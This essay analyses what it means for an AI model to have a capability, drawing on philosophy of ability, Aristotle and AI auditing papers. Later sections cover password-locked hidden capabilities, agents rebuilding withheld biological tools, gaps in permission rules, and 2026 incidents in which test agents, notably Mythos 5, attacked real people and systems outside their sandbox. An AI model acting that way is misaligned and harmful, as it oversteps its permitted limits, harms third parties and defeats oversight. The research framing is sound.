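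At the other extreme, we treat nothing as opportunity and hold the whole situation fixed. The tennis player then loses her ability whenever she puts down her racquet, and a model that repaired a program on Monday cannot repair one on Tuesday if nobody asks it to. Only actual performance would show ability, so we could no longer use ability claims for their main purpose, predicting what someone will manage in a situation that has not come up yet.

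### Absolute and contextual capabilities

AI researchers have drawn a similar distinction in their own terms. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, set out a vocabulary for auditors at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They define a system's available affordances as the environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to it. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with its current affordances, and its *absolute capabilities* are what it could do "given any hypothetical set of available affordances". (They also define an intermediate notion that includes affordances the system could obtain for itself.)

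For example, a system may be absolutely capable of browsing the web but not contextually capable of it, because it has no internet access. A trained system that is in cold storage and has not been loaded is absolutely capable of behaving as a chatbot, but not contextually capable of it. The second example stretches the idea of an opportunity, since nothing is running that could take one. But loading the system does not change its weights, and we say that a sleeping pianist can play the piano.

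Training can also increase absolute capabilities without changing contextual ones. While developers train a language model on a fixed body of text, it can only predict the tokens in the current batch. Sharkey and colleagues point out that its absolute capabilities may still grow a great deal.

The two notions correspond roughly to general and specific ability, but the phrase "any hypothetical set" is a problem. If it means that *some* set of affordances would be enough, then absolute capability has no limit. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers on its own but could do so by finding a calculator online. A calculator is an affordance, so on this reading GPT-4 is absolutely capable of six-digit addition, and so is any system that can pass two numbers to a calculator. Such a system is also absolutely capable of anything else that an imaginable machine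 could do for it.

If "any" instead means *every* set of affordances, hardly any system has absolute capabilities, because it would need to have them even with no affordances at all. Kittle discusses a similar extreme, an ability assessed against all possible circumstances. He thinks such an ability is rarely worth ascribing, because when we say that someone can sing, we don't usually mean anything about singing underwater.

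Sharkey and colleagues clearly mean something more moderate. They intend a system's absolute capabilities to stay constant as its affordances grow, and they expect audits to reveal something about those capabilities. The obvious repair is to add assessment circumstances, so that a system is absolutely capable of a task *relative to* a stated range of tools, texts and settings. Being capable with internet access as the only tool would then be a different standard from being capable with any software that anyone might write for the system.

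*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". This definition is much clearer about the circumstances, but the paper also describes capability as observable and measurable through benchmarks, when what we observe is performance. A system may have an ability that it fails to show under a particular protocol, and its success may not carry over to circumstances that the protocol leaves out.

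Stating the circumstances also affects what we can learn from failure. Sharkey and colleagues warn that tests of behaviour can show that a system has an absolute capability but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one. They hope that examining a system's internal workings will eventually make this possible. Part of the difficulty comes from their definition, which counts every hypothetical affordance, so there is always another one to try. With a stated range, evaluators can at least sample from it, and repeated failure is evidence of inability within that range.

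### Harding and Sharadin on background conditions

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start by asking what the model is. A language model has at its core a function that takes in a list of tokens and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. This function can't process or produce text on its own. It needs a tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, and an inference procedure, which turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token.

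Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function alone and call everything else a background condition. That includes the tokenizer, the inference procedure, any content filters, and instructions that a developer inserts before the user's first message. It also includes the prompting strategy, which is how an evaluator turns a task into an input. They compare these with the conditions for testing Kevin, who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. We need to know how good the light is, how long Kevin gets with each vase, and whether he may pick it up and feel the glaze.

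They draw the line here because of what they call the "fixed point" perspective. To the extent that evaluators hold a feature fixed across all evaluations of a model, it makes sense to treat the feature as part of the model. They leave out the tokenizer because it is not a fixed point. Developers train the core function with a particular tokenizer, but researchers have improved a model's results on a set of abstract puzzles by changing how it splits the input into tokens.

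One worry is that this makes the boundary depend on evaluators' habits. If everyone tested a model with the same search engine attached, the search engine would count as part of the model until someone detached it. Harding and Sharadin mostly accept this. They regard the boundary as largely conventional, and judge a convention by how useful it is for evaluation.

They then propose that a model is able to do something if and only if there is *some* set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They put "try" in scare quotes because they do not assume that models have intentions. A model tries to add, in their sense, if adding is the best explanation of its output. An evaluator can check this by changing the question in ways that should or should not affect the answer. If a model that answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34 is trying to add, its answer should change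 when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign.

This rules out some successes that don't demonstrate ability. Suppose the prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question. Its answer to 23 + 34 is correct, but it would still be 57 if we changed the numbers, so the model is only repeating the number it was given.

Yet "some set of background conditions" is as unlimited as "any hypothetical set of affordances", and requiring the model to try does not fully limit it. Suppose a prompt spells out a digit-by-digit procedure for addition, for a model that otherwise adds badly. The model's answers would change with the numbers and stay the same if the question were reworded. A child who follows written instructions for addition is adding, so the fact that the model is following instructions does not show that it isn't. To decide whether the model can add, we have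 to say whether that prompt belongs to the assessment circumstances.

Harding and Sharadin do set limits for what they call "deployment-specific" abilities. The evaluator decides which background conditions to hold fixed and which to vary, according to how people will use the model. For example, the user of a commercial chatbot can usually change only the prompt. They add that Kevin might have memorised a large number of vases. He would then be no use as a general expert, but he could still do the job for an auctioneer who handled only vases Kevin had seen before. Kevin would have a local ability without the global one, and the auctioneer would give him an opportunity to use it.

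They also consider a perfect content filter, which stops every harmful output of a certain kind from reaching the user. The model and filter together lack the ability to produce such output, but the model itself keeps the ability, which the filter masks. Whittle offered the same choice for the uranium pile and its boron rods, and either description is harmless as long as we say which object we mean. A report that "the chatbot cannot do this" could easily mislead someone who obtained the model without the filter.

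### Tools

In the full setting of the invoice example, the model's record with similar programs supports crediting it with the general ability to fix them, and it has an opportunity to fix this one, so it has the specific ability. The pedant who insisted that only the whole system can fix the program was crediting the system and counting the surrounding software as part of that system. We can also credit the model and count that software as its opportunity.

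Other tools make the choice more important because they do part of the task. A model that uses a calculator, for example, has to recognise that the problem calls for addition, enter the right numbers and report the result. This is enough for a shopkeeper who wants to know the week's takings, and she could fairly say that the model can add them up. But if a teacher wants to know whether the model can do arithmetic, the calculator supplies the answers being tested. A faulty calculator might help to show the difference, because someone who can add will often notice that a total is far too small, whereas someone who can only press the keys will pass it on.

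Sharkey and colleagues note that developers who connect a model to a web browser often add prompts that explain how to use it, and may even train the model further. This is more like giving a beginner a racquet and a manual than giving a trained player a racquet. If the model then browses well, we cannot tell from this alone whether it had lacked the opportunity, the competence or both.

The two groups disagree more directly about scaffolding, which is software that connects several calls to a model. In Tree of Thought, for example, one instance of a model proposes next steps in solving a problem, a second judges them, and the program continues with the most promising. Sharkey and colleagues say that scaffolding influences a system's affordances, though the prompts within it shape the system's capabilities. Harding and Sharadin think that especially complex scaffolding amounts to a change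 in the model's architecture and creates a new model.

Neither answer seems right for every case. If the scaffolding only passes messages between copies of one model, the model supplies everything that affects the answer, and the scaffolding is something like the paper on which a person writes a rough draft. But if a programmer has worked out how to solve the problem and written the method into the scaffolding, leaving the model to fill in small gaps, it would be misleading to credit the model with solving it.

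In the no-run setting, the model lacks an opportunity rather than a competence. Running the invoice program would only show what totals it produces, and the model would still have to find the fault and write the correction. The model keeps its general ability to fix programs that it can run, and it succeeds at this nine times in ten.

The model also has an opportunity to fix the program by reading it, and we supposed that it succeeds at this four times in ten. That rate may be high enough to say that the model can fix the program without running it if a programmer at the firm will check the repair, but it is too low if the firm will use the repair to bill customers that afternoon. We can say that the model can fix the program in the first case and can't in the second without disagreeing about the facts, because the two cases set different thresholds for success.

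### Documents and instructions

A document in the context window can contribute in several ways. It may be the thing the model has to work on, such as the faulty program. It may state a fact the model could not otherwise know, for example that the firm bills some customers on the last day of the month. Or it may teach a method, as a manual for an obscure programming language does. In the extreme case, it contains the answer, and the model only has to copy it.

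There is no sharp line between facts and methods, but methods usually help with more tasks. Knowing when the firm sends its bills helps with this program and perhaps a few others, while the manual helps with every program in the language. A model that needs the manual for all of them lacks the competence to program in that language until it has the manual, even if it can then learn the language quickly. A model that needs only the billing dates already has that competence and is missing a fact about the firm.

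Sharkey and colleagues describe a more worrying case of teaching. A model may be unable to mount cyberattacks, but a system that includes both the model and the documentation for attack software may be able to. They count a system prompt, which a developer places before the user's input, as part of the system. Changing the prompt can therefore change the system's absolute capabilities even though the model's weights stay the same.

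This has the odd consequence that the same documentation gives the system a new capability if the developer puts it in the system prompt, but only changes the system's circumstances if a user pastes it into a message. The model may receive almost the same tokens in both cases. The distinction is still consistent, because the first system carries the documentation into every conversation and the second does not. But an auditor who tests a system without the documentation should not conclude much about what users could do with that system.

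The same problem arises for databases. In one design, software looks up relevant passages and inserts them into the prompt. In another, the network takes in the stored material through internal connections it has learned to use. Sharkey and colleagues suggest treating the database as part of the system in the first design and as part of the model in the second, and recommend new evaluations whenever either kind of database changes.

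In the no-code setting, the missing document is the program itself. Supplying it would not reveal where the fault is or how to correct it. The model therefore has the general ability to fix programs of this sort but no opportunity to fix this one, like the man without a copy of *Emma*. The firm's description does give the model an opportunity to suggest what is probably wrong, but that is a different action, which it may or may not be good at. If the model writes a replacement, it has solved the firm's problem without fixing the firm's program.

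### Permissions, enforced and merely stated

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a later report from Apollo Research, separates permissions from affordances. It defines permissions as a system's authorisations to exercise its capabilities through the affordances available to it. For example, an email account is an affordance, and being allowed to send messages from it without asking is a permission. The report classes both as "extrinsic" factors, in contrast to the system's capabilities and propensities. The definition leaves open whether a system without permission is unable to act, because there are two ways to withhold permission.

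Anthropic explains the difference in its documentation for Claude Code. The software around the model enforces the permission rules and blocks any action they deny when the model attempts it. Written instructions influence what the model tries to do, but not what the software allows. If a rule denies an entire tool, the software normally removes the tool from the model's context, so the model never sees it.

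A rule therefore removes an opportunity only when it is enforced, not when it is merely stated. If a model always obeys a stated rule, that is a fact about its propensities, and the model is still able to break the rule, just as a vegetarian is able to eat meat.

A model can be able to do something even if an instruction makes it certain not to try. If the model would save the file when the instruction was absent or worded differently, there are circumstances in which it tries and succeeds. Harding and Sharadin would count it as able for the same reason, because they look for success under some set of background conditions, and an instruction is one of those conditions. Jaster's account gives some support to the opposite view, since she thinks that the cult member who cannot intend to leave is unable to leave, but a written instruction is easy to vary.

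Enforcement can also be incomplete. Anthropic notes that a rule against commands beginning with "git push", which send a programmer's changes to a shared store of code, does not catch the same command with an extra option in the middle. It warns that such rules are not a security boundary around the program, and recommends a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network however the command is written. A University of Vermont page on Claude Code adds that the agent can reach a user's files through either its built-in file tools or the commands it runs. A control on one route does not automatically cover the other.

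Some rules require approval for an action instead of forbidding it. Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can access, which the operating system enforces, from when it must ask. An agent that must ask before saving has no opportunity to save until someone agrees, provided the software makes it wait. If it waits only because of its instructions, it already has the opportunity.

In the no-save setting, the model can produce a working repair. Whether it can fix the firm's file depends on how the firm has withheld permission. If the computer blocks every way of changing the file, the model has the general ability but no opportunity. If the firm has blocked only the editing tool and the model can still run commands that write to the file, it may have an opportunity that the firm does not know about. If the firm has only written "do not save any changes", the model can save the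 file in Austin's full sense, and the firm is relying on it not to.

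## The ability to acquire an ability, from Aristotle to trainable models

In all five settings of the invoice example, only the model's circumstances change, but developers can also change its weights. Suppose the firm's program is in an obscure programming language and the model fails to repair it even in the full setting, but would succeed after an afternoon of further training. The model is then more like the man who cannot read *Werther* than the man without a copy of *Emma*. But unlike a pocket calculator, which could never learn to repair the program, the model has a *higher-order ability*, an ability to acquire a further ability. It is easy to mistake this for the further ability itself, or to overlook it.

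### Aristotle's three knowers

In *De Anima*, his treatise on the soul, Aristotle gives three senses in which we can call someone a knower (J. A. Smith's translation, reproduced online by Classics in the History of Psychology). We may mean only that the person is human, and so belongs to a kind of creature that can know things. We may mean that the person has learned grammar and can use that knowledge at will if nothing external interferes. Or we may mean that the person is using it right now, such as to recognise a particular letter A.

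The untaught man and the idle grammarian both know grammar only potentially, but in different ways. Aristotle remarks that the two stages have no separate names. Later readers supplied some, and now say that the untaught man has a *first potentiality* for grammar and the idle grammarian a *second potentiality*. Having a second potentiality is much like having a general ability. (The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's three kinds of human capability follow a similar pattern.)

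Instruction changes the untaught man by replacing his ignorance with knowledge. The grammarian changes much less, if at all, when he starts to think about grammar. Aristotle thinks it would be absurd to say that a builder is "altered" when he uses his skill to build a house.

Animals are born able to perceive, so they start at the stage that the grammarian reached by learning. But the grammarian can think about grammar whenever he wishes, whereas nobody can see without something to look at. Some powers therefore can't be exercised without the right surroundings, even when the agent needs no further change.

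### Builders who are not building

The Megarians, a rival school, held that a thing can act only while it is acting, so a builder can build only while he is building. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle replies that a builder would then lose his art whenever he stopped work. People acquire an art by learning it, and lose it by forgetting, by accident or through the passage of time. A builder who stops for lunch doesn't forget his art or relearn it before he starts again, so the Megarians cannot explain how he got it back.

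He also objects that people would go blind many times a day, whenever they were not seeing anything. Nothing would be hot or sweet unless someone was perceiving it. And nothing could change, because a sitting person would be unable to stand up and so would sit forever.

The last objection works only if someone who is unable to do something now will never do it. A Megarian could say that a person becomes able to stand at the moment she stands. The example of the builder at lunch is harder to answer, because even if the Megarian uses "can" only for people who are acting, he still needs another word for what a resting builder has and a resting novice lacks.

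Aristotle also explains how a power relates to the conditions for using it. Heat can only make things hot, and it must do so whenever it comes into the right kind of contact with something that can be heated. Medical skill can produce either health or disease, so the doctor's desire or will has to determine which. A doctor who wants to heal will do so when a suitable patient is present.

Aristotle thinks we don't need to add "if nothing external prevents it", because a power to act is a power to act only in certain conditions, and those conditions already exclude hindrances. This is close to Kittle's view that every ability has assessment circumstances. Ben's ability to swim is not an ability to swim while tied to a chair, so the rope is not an exception to it.

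In this passage, Aristotle writes that an agent has the power when the thing to be acted on is present and in a certain state. If he means that a doctor loses her power whenever she is alone, he has conceded a good deal to the Megarians. His replies to them fit better with the reading that her power is a power to treat a patient who is present.

### Earth, brass and the violin

This leaves open when a thing begins to be potentially something else. Aristotle says that earth is not yet potentially a human being. It must first become seed, and perhaps even that is not enough, because the seed must still enter something else and change. Nor is earth potentially a statue, since it must first become brass. Building materials are potentially a house when nothing in them prevents them from becoming one and nothing must be "added or taken away or changed".

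The last condition makes more sense if it covers only changes needed before the builder can start. Taken literally, it is too strict, because a builder changes the materials by cutting and joining them. On the looser reading, an untaught adult passes a similar test for grammar, because a teacher could begin today, while a newborn fails it. Potentiality is also not transitive on this reading. Earth is potentially brass and brass is potentially a statue, but earth is not potentially a statue.

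The contemporary philosopher Barbara Vetter uses the term *iterated potentiality* for, roughly, a potentiality to acquire a potentiality. Neither she nor her desk can play the violin, but she has an iterated potentiality to play because, unlike the desk, she could learn. In her definition, an object has a one-step potentiality for an outcome if it has a potentiality for that outcome. It has a two-step potentiality if it has a potentiality to be such that *something* has a one-step potentiality for the outcome, and so on without limit.

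The "something" can be a different object from the one we started with. A violin teacher exercises her ability to teach when her student becomes able to play. A dye can give cloth the power to look red, and the dye may no longer exist by the time anyone looks at the cloth.

Earth may therefore have an iterated potentiality to be a statue even if Aristotle is right that it is not potentially one. But iterated potentiality is a very broad notion. Vetter uses it to define possibility itself, so that an outcome is possible if something has, had or will have an iterated potentiality for it. If we allow any number of steps and any amount of help, "this model could acquire the ability" means little more than that some system could have it. We have to say what the steps are to make the claim informative.

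### Where AI systems fall

An untrained network has an architecture, but its parameters usually start with random values. Engineers could train much the same network to write text, play chess or detect fraud. It resembles Aristotle's earth more than his untaught man, because a little teaching would not enable it to repair programs in an obscure language. It would first have to become a very different thing, a pretrained model. Sun and colleagues' definition of a model requires trained parameters, so the untrained network is not yet one. Sharkey and colleagues exclude the random outputs of an untrained system from what they count as its behaviours. The architecture still matters, since no amount of training would teach a network with only a hundred parameters to write programs.

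A pretrained model has learned to predict the next token across a large body of text. For some tasks it is like the idle grammarian, and for others like the untaught man. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two cases can look identical at first, because a model may fail a task whether its capability is latent or absent.

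Researchers can also build a model whose ability is latent. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide capabilities unless given a password, in *The Elicitation Game*. The password contains no information about how to do the task, so typing it changes the model's circumstances without giving it new competence.

Other models need fine-tuning, which is further training on a more specific set of examples. Whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or creates one is disputed, but it changes the weights either way. So if the agent is the model, fine-tuning changes the agent.

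In-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, is harder to classify. The weights do not change, and the effect disappears when the examples leave the context window. If the agent is the model, it already had the general ability to do the task from examples, and the user only supplied an opportunity. If the agent is the whole system, including the current conversation, it has learned something that it will lose when the conversation ends.

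The examples can also serve different purposes. Donoway and colleagues note that the right response to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single example can show the model which kind of response is wanted without teaching it any arithmetic. But if the prompt contains a hundred sentences in an invented language, with translations, the examples supply vocabulary and grammar, as a manual does for an obscure programming language. Before it saw them, the model had only the higher-order ability to learn to translate the language.

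### How short the route can be

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, measured how few parameters developers need to train to improve a model's performance. The experiments trained a small random subset and left the rest unchanged. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Ten thousand parameters would be 0.001% of a billion-parameter model.

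If a model scores 20% before fine-tuning and 80% after it, closing half the gap means reaching 50%, which does not mean the model has acquired half the skill. Training few parameters can still be demanding in other ways, since adjusting a hundred parameters could require thousands of examples.

Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much a model learns from the examples. Before the model trains on each example, it predicts the answer, and the measure records how many bits of surprise the correct answer causes. An answer to which the model gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and an answer it was sure of costs nothing. If ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are these costs for *n* examples, and L is the average cost of a new example once training is over, then the *excess description length* is

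(ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

Suppose two models train on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and both start by giving each answer a probability of one half. After one example, the first model gives the right answer to every question a probability of 1. The second stays at one half for 60 examples before it does the same. Their scores match at the start and end of training, but the excess description length is 1 bit for the first model and 60 bits for the second.

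*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models and reports that when a model already has a capability, a few bits in a single example are often enough to unlock a large fraction of its maximum performance. Teaching a new capability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information.

The distance also depends on what the model has already learned. Donoway and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers first taught models a skill such as multiplication in a different notation. The target task then looked like one the models could already do, and the information thresholds that separate the two kinds of learning fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. These thresholds mark how many bits each trained parameter can absorb before training only a few parameters does worse than training all of them. The earlier training was roughly like turning earth into brass before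 making a statue, though it also took resources.

A small number of bits does not always mean that the ability was close. If the answers in the training data are random, the excess description length is near zero because there is nothing to learn. The number of bits has to be small compared with a real improvement, and it also depends on the training method. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes comparing the suspect model with control models of similar size that researchers believe lack the behaviour. If the suspect model learns the behaviour much better than the controls when training can change only a small fraction of the parameters, this would be evidence that it already had the behaviour.

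### Students and speakers

If a model can acquire an ability this easily, perhaps we should say that it already has the ability, since otherwise our claims may be poor guides to what will happen. If a stranger could train a model for a task in an afternoon, someone who relied on "the model cannot do this" in the morning might be badly wrong by the evening. Donoway and colleagues similarly worry that people with limited resources may be able to draw out latent capabilities.

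We also say that people can do things despite other kinds of delay. Suppose a concert starts in an hour. One pianist knows the piece but is an hour's drive away. Another is at the piano with the score but would need an hour to learn the piece. If both are equally reliable, the organisers have little reason to prefer either, so it may seem arbitrary to say that only the first pianist can play the piece.

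The obvious objection is that this erases the difference between a student and a speaker. Someone who could learn Portuguese quickly does not speak it yet, so she cannot help a patient who needs an interpreter now. We would also see the difference between the pianists if we put both at the piano and asked them to play immediately. Even if both changes take an hour, the absent pianist needs a change of circumstances, while the one in the hall needs to change herself.

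The generous rule also counts too many people as able. If anyone who is one short lesson away from an ability already has it, then someone two lessons away is one lesson away from having it, so by the same rule she has it too. Repeating this step would make a complete beginner count as able to speak fluent Portuguese. A limit on the *total* training needed would stop this, but then we are reporting how far someone is from an ability and calling everyone within a certain distance "able".

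I think the argument for generosity shows that, for some decisions, a short route to an ability can matter as much as the ability itself. The concert organisers can reasonably treat the two pianists alike. But it doesn't follow that both can play the piece now, and it is more informative to say that a model currently fails but would succeed after a stated amount of training.

### Cost, data and outside help

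We could still ask how much change is too much for a model to count as *nearly* able to do something. Cost is the easiest measure to understand, but it reflects the buyer's budget as much as the model. A training run that is a minor expense for a large company may be unaffordable for a student. And if computing became cheaper overnight, the model would be closer to the ability by this measure even though it hadn't changed.

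The amount of information in the training data is more revealing, because it limits what the training can supply. A few bits cannot contain a method for multiplying large numbers. If a model multiplies well after learning only a few bits from its examples, most of the method was presumably in the model beforehand. The training is then like healing Fred's broken arm, which changes Fred but does not teach him to do handstands. If the training has to supply the method, it is more like teaching German to the man who cannot read *Werther*. The inference is weaker for very simple tasks, since a model can learn to answer "yes" to everything from very little information.

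Aristotle separates things that develop by themselves when nothing hinders them from things that need an outside agent, as bricks need a builder. A person with a textbook can often teach herself. A model in ordinary fine-tuning is more like the bricks, because other people choose the examples, start the training and decide when to stop. It would be natural to say that these people are able to make the model competent. Saying that the model is able to learn would be a little misleading, because it suggests that the model could do so alone. In-context learning usually needs less help, since a user can type in a few examples without any access to the weights. A system that could collect its own examples and start its own training would need less help still, if it could get the data and computing time.

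## When an agent can obtain a missing opportunity for itself

A missing opportunity is often easier to get than a missing ability. A tennis player who has left her racquet at home can borrow one at her club's desk, which is easier than learning to play. Her coach would be right that she has no racquet with her, but wrong to conclude that she cannot play this afternoon.

Alongside absolute and contextual capabilities, Sharkey and colleagues define a system's *reachable capabilities* as what it could do with its current affordances and all those it could eventually obtain from its present situation. GPT-4 may be unable to do six-digit addition by itself, but the task is within its reachable capabilities if it can browse the web and find a calculator. A chatbot in cold storage has no reachable capabilities because it cannot act to obtain any affordances.

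The distinction between "contextual" and "reachable" is less clear than it looks. GPT-4 in the example already has a browser, and browsers can open calculator pages, so we could say that it can already get the sum with a few extra steps. Most actions have preliminary steps, and we wouldn't normally call a pianist's ability to play merely reachable because she has to lift the lid first. But the calculator deserves separate treatment because the system lacks it at the start and might fail to get it.

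A reachable capability also resembles a higher-order ability, except that the system acquires an opportunity instead of a competence. Sometimes it acquires both, as when a model finds a programming manual online and then learns the language from it.

### A chain of abilities and opportunities

If someone asks a model for 482,917 + 365,408, the model may be able to use a calculator. To do so, it has to recognise that it may get the sum wrong, find a calculator that works, enter both numbers correctly and copy the result into its answer. Each step needs its own ability and its own opportunity, and the opportunity usually comes from the step before. A model might be excellent at entering numbers but never do it, because it confidently gives a wrong answer without looking for help. Overconfidence can therefore limit what a system can do even when every tool it needs is easily available.

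Let *p*₁ be the chance that the system succeeds at the first step, *p*₂ the chance that it succeeds at the second once it has completed the first, and so on. The chance of completing all *n* steps is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

If every step is equally difficult, the results are as follows.

| Steps in the chain | 90% success at each step | 99% success at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
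| 4 | 66% | 96% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |

The more reliable system is only slightly more likely to complete one step, but almost seven times as likely to complete all twenty. Second attempts help in the same way. If a system with a 90% success rate per step notices each failure and gets one independent second try, its rate rises to 99%, which moves it from the middle column to the last.

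Real attempts are rarely independent, though. A model that misreads a web page once will probably misread it again, and some failures prevent further attempts, as when a website locks an account after too many wrong passwords. If any step is impossible, the chance of completing the whole sequence is zero, unless the system can find a way around that step.

Repeating the whole chain also raises the chance of success. If a chain succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent runs succeeds is 63%. Whether we should call a result with a 1% chance "reachable" depends on why we are asking. A shopkeeper who wants her takings added up would say no, but someone worried about even one break-in might say yes, especially if the system can keep trying.

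### How far "reachable" extends

Sharkey and colleagues' definition of reachable capabilities includes whatever affordances a system could "eventually" obtain, with no time limit. Given an email account and a few years, a competent system might earn money, rent computers and hire people. If all of that counts, the reachable capabilities of any well-connected system will come close to its absolute capabilities. Vetter's iterated potentiality was uninformative for much the same reason.

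A claim that a system can obtain a missing opportunity for itself should specify the starting point, the time and resources allowed, and how often the system must succeed. For example, someone could test the claim that "from this account, the system could obtain a calculator within a day, without spending money, nine times in ten."

It is less obvious whether an agent obtains an opportunity for itself when another person has to provide it. We would say that the tennis player can get a racquet if the club members usually lend her one when she asks. By the same reasoning, if the model cannot open a file, asks an administrator for access and gets it, the model seems to have obtained the opportunity for itself, even though the administrator supplied it and could have refused. The asking matters because if a member had left a racquet on the player's bench before she said anything, she would have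 gained an opportunity without obtaining it for herself.

It seems best, then, to count an opportunity that a persuaded person grants, provided that the person would grant it in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the system asks and would not have granted it anyway. The person's decision is one more uncertain step in the chain. It may be harder to predict than whether a web page will load, but the difference is in how well we know the probability. If the access leads to harm, the administrator may deserve much of the blame, but that is a separate question.

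We should still distinguish a person who provides access from one who does the job. If the model emails an accountant and she adds up the numbers, the model has obtained the total without doing any addition. The same doubt applies to the online calculator, so strictly speaking, the example shows only that GPT-4 can obtain the correct sum. The result may be all that matters to someone who cares about a system's effects on the world.

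### Rebuilding a tool that its developer withholds

Some developers of AI tools for biology keep the code and trained models private to protect their business or prevent misuse. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) describes another approach, managed access, which sets tiers according to the tool's risk and the type of access a user might receive. Both approaches deny the opportunity to use a tool to people who might be competent to use it. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, argue that coding agents could help people get around such safeguards by building or modifying tools.

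The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a test of this possibility on 26 October 2026, which it ran with SecureBio. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains the concern that safeguards around a closed tool may not work if someone can reverse-engineer the tool from limited public information.

In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to rebuild three published tools of increasing complexity. The simplest was closed-source and the other two were public. Each agent worked without internet access and received training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the abstract of the paper about the tool or the full paper. The researchers scored one function of each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's score. Each agent made three attempts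 per tool with the abstract and three with the full paper, for a total of 72 attempts.

On the simplest tool, every agent averaged between 99% and 102% of the original's score. On the next tool, agents given the full paper averaged between 77% and 110%. The researchers do not take scores above 100% to mean that an agent built a better tool, because the agents were optimising for the one measure used to score them.

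No attempt clearly reproduced the most complex tool. One agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 100%, but its submissions looked up known answers instead of generating new ones. The others mostly scored at or near zero. The researchers also ran the tool's original training code on the same 12-hour budget, and it scored zero too, so the low scores do not show that the agents lacked the competence; they may not have had an adequate opportunity.

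Successes may also reflect memory, because the agents' underlying models may have seen the papers or the public code during training. An automated judge found clear or suggestive signs of recall in 24 of the 72 attempts, 17 of them on the middle tool. If an agent remembers how a tool works instead of working it out from a description, its success is weaker evidence of how it would do with tools that nobody has discussed in public. The judge flagged only three of the 24 attempts on the closed tool, although that tool's paper may also have been in the training data.

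Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding a tool's code does not by itself control who has access to what the tool can do. The evidence supports this for simpler tools. An attempt cost between $13 and $31 on average, depending on the tool, so the price would stop few people, although larger tools would need far more computing. Publishing less might not help much either. On the middle tool, the agents averaged 84.5% of the original's score with only the abstract and 92.2% with the whole paper. On the other two, having the whole paper made no clear difference.

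But the researchers supplied the data and the computer, so they did not test whether an agent could obtain them for someone who had neither. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a developer could protect a tool by withholding its training data, an option that Muthupandiyan and colleagues think deserves more study. NTI points out that managed access also lets a provider oversee how people use a tool. A rebuilt copy would escape that oversight even if it performed only one of the original's functions.

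An agent can help even when a tool is freely available. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) suggests that agents may reduce the expertise people need by choosing a suitable tool, explaining it and helping to run it. In such cases the user already has the opportunity, and the agent makes up for missing competence.

### Three ways to be wrong about a missing opportunity

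In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real computer systems or people during cybersecurity tests. In each case, the evaluators had expected the agents to stay within the test. They made different mistakes, and only one of those mistakes was underestimating what agents could reach.

#### The opportunity was already there

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. *Модель Mythos від Anthropic створювала фейкові особистості для обману людей*, in the Ukrainian outlet Компьютерное Обозрение, reports that the model was supposedly in a simulation with no network, but an operational error in Anthropic's work with an outside testing partner had left internet access open. The open connection gave the model the opportunity to reach outside systems, whether or not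 the model or its testers believed the test was offline.

Meta and Google may have had similar cases. The Indian Express, in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, lists both among the companies that have disclosed undesired behaviour by agents. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, includes Meta's case among the incidents that exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. Neither article describes the settings in enough detail to show whether the agents had the opportunity from the start.

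#### The limit was only an expectation

AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection in its own test. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, most of them as part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

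The limit in this case was hardly a rule. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes AISI's technical report as acknowledging that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they must not do online. AISI had assumed that models trained to behave well would not need such instructions. This was an assumption about the models' propensities, since they clearly had the opportunity.

Later experiments suggest that more information would not have been enough. AISI's researchers repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and The Indian Express reports that it attacked no less often. Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, and Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. The models differed greatly in their tendency to attack even though they had similar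 opportunities. Telling a model who its target is does not forbid anything, so these results do not show whether a clear prohibition would have worked.

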